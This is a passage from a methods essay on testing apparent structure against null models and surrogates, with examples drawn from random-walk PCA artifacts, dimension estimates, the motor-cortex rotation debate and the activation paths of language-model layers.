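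The evidence about hallucination is much weaker. Du and Tanaka-Ishii chose the article on which models' dimensions differed most, and asked seven models to continue its list of philosophers. The two models they classed as recalling real names, both from the Falcon3 family, had dimensions of 6.7 and 8.5, while the other five had dimensions between 3.1 and 4.4. If dimension and recall were unrelated, those two would have the highest values by chance one time in 21. One of the models classed as hallucinating, Qwen2.5-32B, also named two of the philosophers correctly.

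## Tests that separate structure from artifact

To test a pattern against a null model, researchers first express the pattern as a number, such as component 1's share of the variance or the layer where an arch turns. They then generate many artificial data sets, called surrogates, from the null model and calculate the same number for each. If the real value is more extreme than the values from all 999 surrogates, the p-value is 1/1,000. A low p-value is evidence against only that null model.

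### Surrogates for a path

For a training trajectory or a path through layers, the surrogates should themselves be paths:

| Surrogate | Keeps | Removes | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real step lengths, random directions | Number, sizes and order of steps | All directions | Steps are related to one another or favour some directions |
| Real steps with random signs | Also the directions that the noise favours | Drift, persistence, any pull towards a centre | Steps are related over time |
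| Real steps in shuffled order | Step sizes and directions, start and end points | Order of the steps | The order matters |
| Steps with random phases, added up | Start, end and persistence of each coordinate | Timing, relations between coordinates | Coordinates change together or at particular times |

A path can differ from a walk with random directions just because its noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Flipping the sign of each real step at random avoids this problem, because a step and its reverse contribute equally to the covariance of the steps. If the steps have momentum, flipping whole blocks of successive steps preserves most of it.

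The random-phase method writes each coordinate as a sum of Fourier modes, each with an amplitude and a phase. The coordinate's autocorrelation (its similarity to itself at each delay) depends only on the amplitudes, so randomising the phases gives a new series, called a surrogate, that is just as smooth. But the Fourier transform treats the recording as a loop. If the method is applied directly to an arch, the surrogates contain complete cycles instead of half-cycles, and the arch looks unusual only because of how they were made. Randomising the phases of the steps between successive points instead, keeping their mean, and then adding up the steps preserves both endpoints.

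### Old axes on new data

Moore and Ahmed proposed a check that splits the path in time. They ran PCA on the first half of a random walk and measured how much of the second half's variance lay along the resulting axes. The later steps of a free walk are independent of the earlier ones, so the old axes should capture no more of the later variance than arbitrary axes would.

One simulated random walk in 100 dimensions moved equally in every direction, while another moved ten times as far per step in 14 dimensions as in the remaining 86. Ordinary PCA put most of the variance on component 1 in both cases. Projecting the second half of each walk onto axes fitted to the first half largely removed this concentration. Splitting the second half into 25-step pieces and averaging the variances within each piece removed almost all of it. The components of the even walk then had roughly equal variances,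 while 14 components of the uneven walk had clearly larger variances than the rest.

The short pieces help because the variance of a long walk along any one axis depends mostly on a single slow wave of random size. The standard deviation of that variance is about 90% of its mean. Averaging over 20 independent pieces reduces that ratio to 20%.

In a free random walk, a PCA axis fitted to the first half is roughly a weighted sum of random steps, so it holds about 1/R of the second half's variance, where R is the participation ratio of the steps. For noise of equal variance in all 10,000 dimensions, the top two axes hold 76% of the variance in the first half and about 0.02% in the second.

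Phantom oscillations fail a test that splits the data in time, which checks whether the path keeps using the same directions in space. They survive ordinary cross-validation, which usually splits the neurons or the trials and leaves the time axis whole. A steady drift would pass the time split, and so would momentum that carries over the split, unless the researchers leave a gap there. A network that began something new halfway through would fail, so a failure doesn't prove that the path is noise.

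Moore and Ahmed had to test the influenza data differently, because laboratories measure distances between viruses and antibody samples, not between pairs of viruses. They used the fact that the squared distance between two points of a random walk grows on average in proportion to the number of steps between them. In n dimensions, the squared distance for a single pair of points has a standard deviation of √(2/n) times its mean, which is 100% in two dimensions, 45% in ten and 14% in a hundred. A plot of squared distance against the number of steps is therefore much closer to a straight line for a high-dimensional walk.

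They averaged the positions of the strains and antibody samples for each year and plotted the squared distances between years, which gave nearly a straight line. They compared the line's regularity with that of 10,000 simulated walks for each number of dimensions. This gave their lower limit of ten dimensions, and they consider 30 or more quite likely. The limit is conservative because measurement error and uneven yearly changes would make the real line less regular. Walks that avoid their own past, as a virus should if people are immune to its earlier forms, gave similar results.

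In the same plot for a training trajectory, a straight line is consistent with a free random walk, a curve that levels off suggests a pull towards a centre, and a curve that steepens suggests drift or momentum.

### Checks on a dimension estimate

Very different datasets could give the same dimension estimate, so estimates at several sample sizes N and neighbourhood scales k are more informative than a single one. The table uses the earlier approximations for nearest neighbours in an evenly filled ball and in a noisy sheet. At 1,000 points, the sheet's noise is about a third of the distance between neighbours.

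| Points | 60-dimensional ball without noise | Two-dimensional sheet with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 41 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 43 | 22 |

Both estimates rise with more data, but only the ball's gets closer to its true dimension. Changing k distinguishes the two cases. With 100,000 points, using the hundredth nearest neighbour instead of the first lowers the sheet's estimate from 22 to 2.2, but the ball's only from 43 to 37.

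Comparisons between categories need equal numbers of samples and, for text, matched vocabularies, since the number of distinct words alone reversed the ranking of nouns and prepositions. For a path, researchers can exclude neighbours that are close in time and widen the excluded window until the estimate stops changing. If it settles, the system has returned close to earlier states often enough to measure the dimension of the region it occupies. If the estimate keeps rising, as it does for a random walk, the recording is too short to measure that dimension.

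Synthetic data of known dimension show how large an estimator's bias is. Suppose an estimator returns 41 for 10,000 activations, and also returns 41 for 10,000 points sampled from a ball with about 60 dimensions. A closer comparison uses normally distributed points with the same covariance matrix as the activations. These points keep the activations' linear spread but not their curvature or clusters. If the estimate for the activations is well below the estimate for these points, linear spread can't explain the difference. Clusters still could, so the next synthetic dataset should have clusters of the same sizes as those in the activations.

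### Rotations in motor cortex

Neuroscientists have argued for over a decade about rotations in motor cortex activity, a pattern that raises most of these problems. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues recorded neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. Each of the nine data sets covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach. During the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, the state of the population rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when the reaches themselves went in opposite directions. This was surprising because reaching is not rhythmic. Churchland and colleagues proposed that motor cortex generates movement through its own dynamics rather than encoding quantities such as the hand's speed.

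They found the rotation with a method called jPCA. It reduces the recordings to six principal components, x, and fits the equation

dx/dt = Mx, where Mᵀ = −M.

The condition on M makes xᵀMx equal to its own negative, so it must be zero. The fitted motion is therefore always at right angles to x, so it circles the origin. The plane with the strongest rotation held 28% of the variance on average, and the constrained equation fitted nearly as well as an unconstrained one. The constrained equation fitted poorly for muscle recordings and for simulated neurons that encoded the hand's movement.

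Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, reanalysed one of the data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. When they sorted the neurons by the time of their peak activity, they found a wave of activity that passed through the neurons in roughly the same order for every reach. They then simulated neurons that each fired in a single burst, slightly later than the neuron before, with a random strength for each reach. Nothing in the simulation was specific to movement, but jPCA still produced circles when the start of the wave varied between groups of reaches. The circles disappeared when all the neurons fired at once. This is the delayed-burst effect that Kobak and colleagues described.

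Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to turn the monkeys' recordings into a circle and a figure-eight, and the fits carried over to reaches that the regression had not used. Their simulated population did pass through its states in a fixed order, but it had no mechanism that generates movement by rotating. Dyer and Kording therefore go slightly too far when they cite this work for the claim that jPCA can find rotations that don't exist.

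Churchland and colleagues had used shuffled data as a control, but Lebedev and colleagues found a problem with this kind of test. Shuffling the reaches separately for each neuron leaves the neuron's average response unchanged, and those averages show the firing order. jPCA normally subtracts the averages before fitting, which left only noise in the shuffled data. Without the subtraction, jPCA produced circles from the shuffled data too. Churchland and colleagues subtracted the averages to study how activity differs between reaches. If every reach followed the same path, the data would reveal little about whether the current state determines the next one.

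### Surrogates that keep three kinds of correlation

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, developed a stricter control. It treats the recordings as a block of numbers z, with time, neurons and conditions (here, kinds of reach) along its three edges. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, a 2021 study of hearing that uses the method, gives the formulas. For times i and j, the covariance is

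Σᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σ_c zᵢₖ_c zⱼₖ_c,

summed over all neurons k and conditions c, after removing the averages. Similar tables give the covariances between neurons and between conditions. The method draws surrogates that match all three tables on average but are otherwise as random as possible. They are as smooth as the recordings, and have similar correlations between neurons and between reaches.

*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) reports, in its history of the dispute, that the rotations in motor cortex were stronger than those in these surrogates. Smoothness and simple correlations are therefore not enough to explain them.

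But a consistent firing order could also make the data score higher than the surrogates. The time table may show that activity at 100 milliseconds resembles activity at 150, and the neuron table may show that neurons A and B respond alike, but neither shows whether A fires before B. In the surrogates, A is therefore as likely, on average, to lead B as to follow it. The test can't distinguish dynamics that generate the activity from a wave of activity with some other cause.

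*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues, 2021) showed this with artificial networks that moved a simulated arm and received feedback from it. Some of the networks had no recurrent connections (connections between neurons in the same layer), so their activity could change only in response to changing input. The table compares the output layers of the networks without recurrent connections with recordings from monkeys. "Rotation" is the jPCA equation, and "any linear rule" is the same equation without the restriction on M.

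| Data | Task | Rotation, R² | p | Any linear rule, R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Resist a push | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.83 | <0.001 |
| Recurrent network | Reach | 0.70 | <0.001 | 0.83 | <0.001 |
| Network without recurrence | Resist a push | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| Network without recurrence | Reach | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Monkeys, motor cortex | Resist a push | 0.41 | <0.001 | 0.50 | <0.001 |
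| Monkeys, somatosensory and parietal cortex | Resist a push | 0.49 | <0.001 | 0.56 | <0.001 |

Every rotation exceeded its surrogates, even in networks that could not generate rotation internally, so rotation is not evidence that motor cortex generates its activity on its own. Among the networks, the unrestricted rule exceeded the surrogates only in those with recurrent connections. It also exceeded them in the monkeys. That difference between networks might help identify the source, but it rests on very few networks.

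The surrogates also had substantial rotation. In the first row, their median R² was 0.27, about half the network's value. In a task where the arm followed a steadily moving target, the rotation had an R² of only 0.13 but was still significant. A small p-value therefore doesn't mean that rotation dominates the activity. Kalidindi and colleagues also found the test unreliable with fewer than 30 signals, so they did not use it for the six muscles.

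Other evidence also supports the engine view. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* (2016) compared how many basic patterns are needed to describe neural recordings across neurons and across conditions. Motor cortex needed fewer across conditions, as expected if a few starting states determine whole movements, while visual cortex needed fewer across neurons, as expected if its neurons respond to outside signals. Among existing models of motor cortex, only dynamical ones also needed fewer patterns across conditions.

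In *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified a rotating pattern in the brain activity of mice at rest. The pattern's phase when a randomly timed cue arrived predicted whether a mouse would pull a lever. Because the cue's timing was random, the cue can't have caused the phase, but a slow signal such as alertness could influence both the phase and the response.

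### Null models that keep too little or too much

A null model that preserves too few of the data's properties makes almost any dataset look significant, and ordinary shuffles often have this fault. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (2020) notes that shuffling time points preserves a recording's dimensionality but not its smoothness, while shuffling conditions does the reverse. A pattern that depends on both properties will therefore look significant against either shuffle, even if it reflects nothing beyond them.

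A null model can also preserve the effect that researchers want to test. For example, a common way to randomise phases while preserving correlations between coordinates is to shift the phase of every coordinate by the same random amount at each frequency. This leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so every surrogate has the same explained variances as the real data, and the test cannot show that any variance share is unusual. The surrogates also preserve any consistent delay between coordinates, and therefore any rotation.

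The best null model often implements a specific alternative explanation. Kalidindi and colleagues' networks without recurrent connections are a better test of the claim that motor cortex generates rotations internally than another shuffle would be, because they do the task without the proposed mechanism. Similarly, researchers can test a claim about learning by comparing a language model with a copy that has random weights. The copy has the same architecture and input text but lacks everything learned in training.

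### A protocol for an arch across layers

Suppose researchers average the residual-stream paths of 1,000 prompts through a 32-layer model. PCA gives an arch that turns at layer 21, and the first two components hold 80% of the variance. They claim that the model stops interpreting the question at layer 21 and starts preparing the answer. They could test this claim as follows.

1. Measure the length of each step in the average path. Suppose that the steps are three times as long in the last 16 layers as in the first 16. If they were all perpendicular, the spring equation would put the turn at about layer 21 and about 81% of the variance in two components. In that case, neither number supports the claim.

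2. Repeat the PCA on the path up to layer 21 only. The perpendicular steps would now give an arch that turns at about layer 16. A path that headed one way until layer 21 and then changed course would be nearly straight over this range.

3. Look for the change of course in the full space. For each possible boundary, calculate the average cosine between steps on the same side and subtract the average for steps on opposite sides. Neighbouring layers may have similar outputs, which would make this difference positive even without a boundary. The surrogates should therefore have the same average cosine at each separation between layers, but no special layer. Since the researchers chose layer 21 after seeing the plot, they should compare the largest difference across all boundaries in the real path with the largest in each surrogate.

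4. Find a second measurement that doesn't use the path, such as the first layer from which a probe can read the answer. Then compare models whose steps grow at different rates. If the arch is generic, its turn will follow the point where the path has covered half its length. If it marks a stage, it should follow the probe.

A claim that passes all four steps still describes only where the activations lie. To find out what later layers use, researchers have to change the activations, as they did in the experiments on months and character counts.

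Researchers could take two prompts that ask for a country's capital and differ only in the country named. They would copy the activations for the country's name from one prompt into the other, one layer at a time, and run the remaining layers. If the model has finished processing the question by layer 21, copying should change the answer before that layer and have little effect after it. A gradual decline in the effect over many layers would be evidence against a sharp boundary. Copying from a prompt that names the same country in different words should not change the answer at any layer.

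Even a sharp boundary would not show that the model uses the arch. To test this, the researchers would need to change an activation's coordinate on component 2, within the range that occurs naturally at that layer, and keep the rest of the activation fixed. If this affects the output no more than an equally large change in a random direction, they have no evidence that the model uses the arch.
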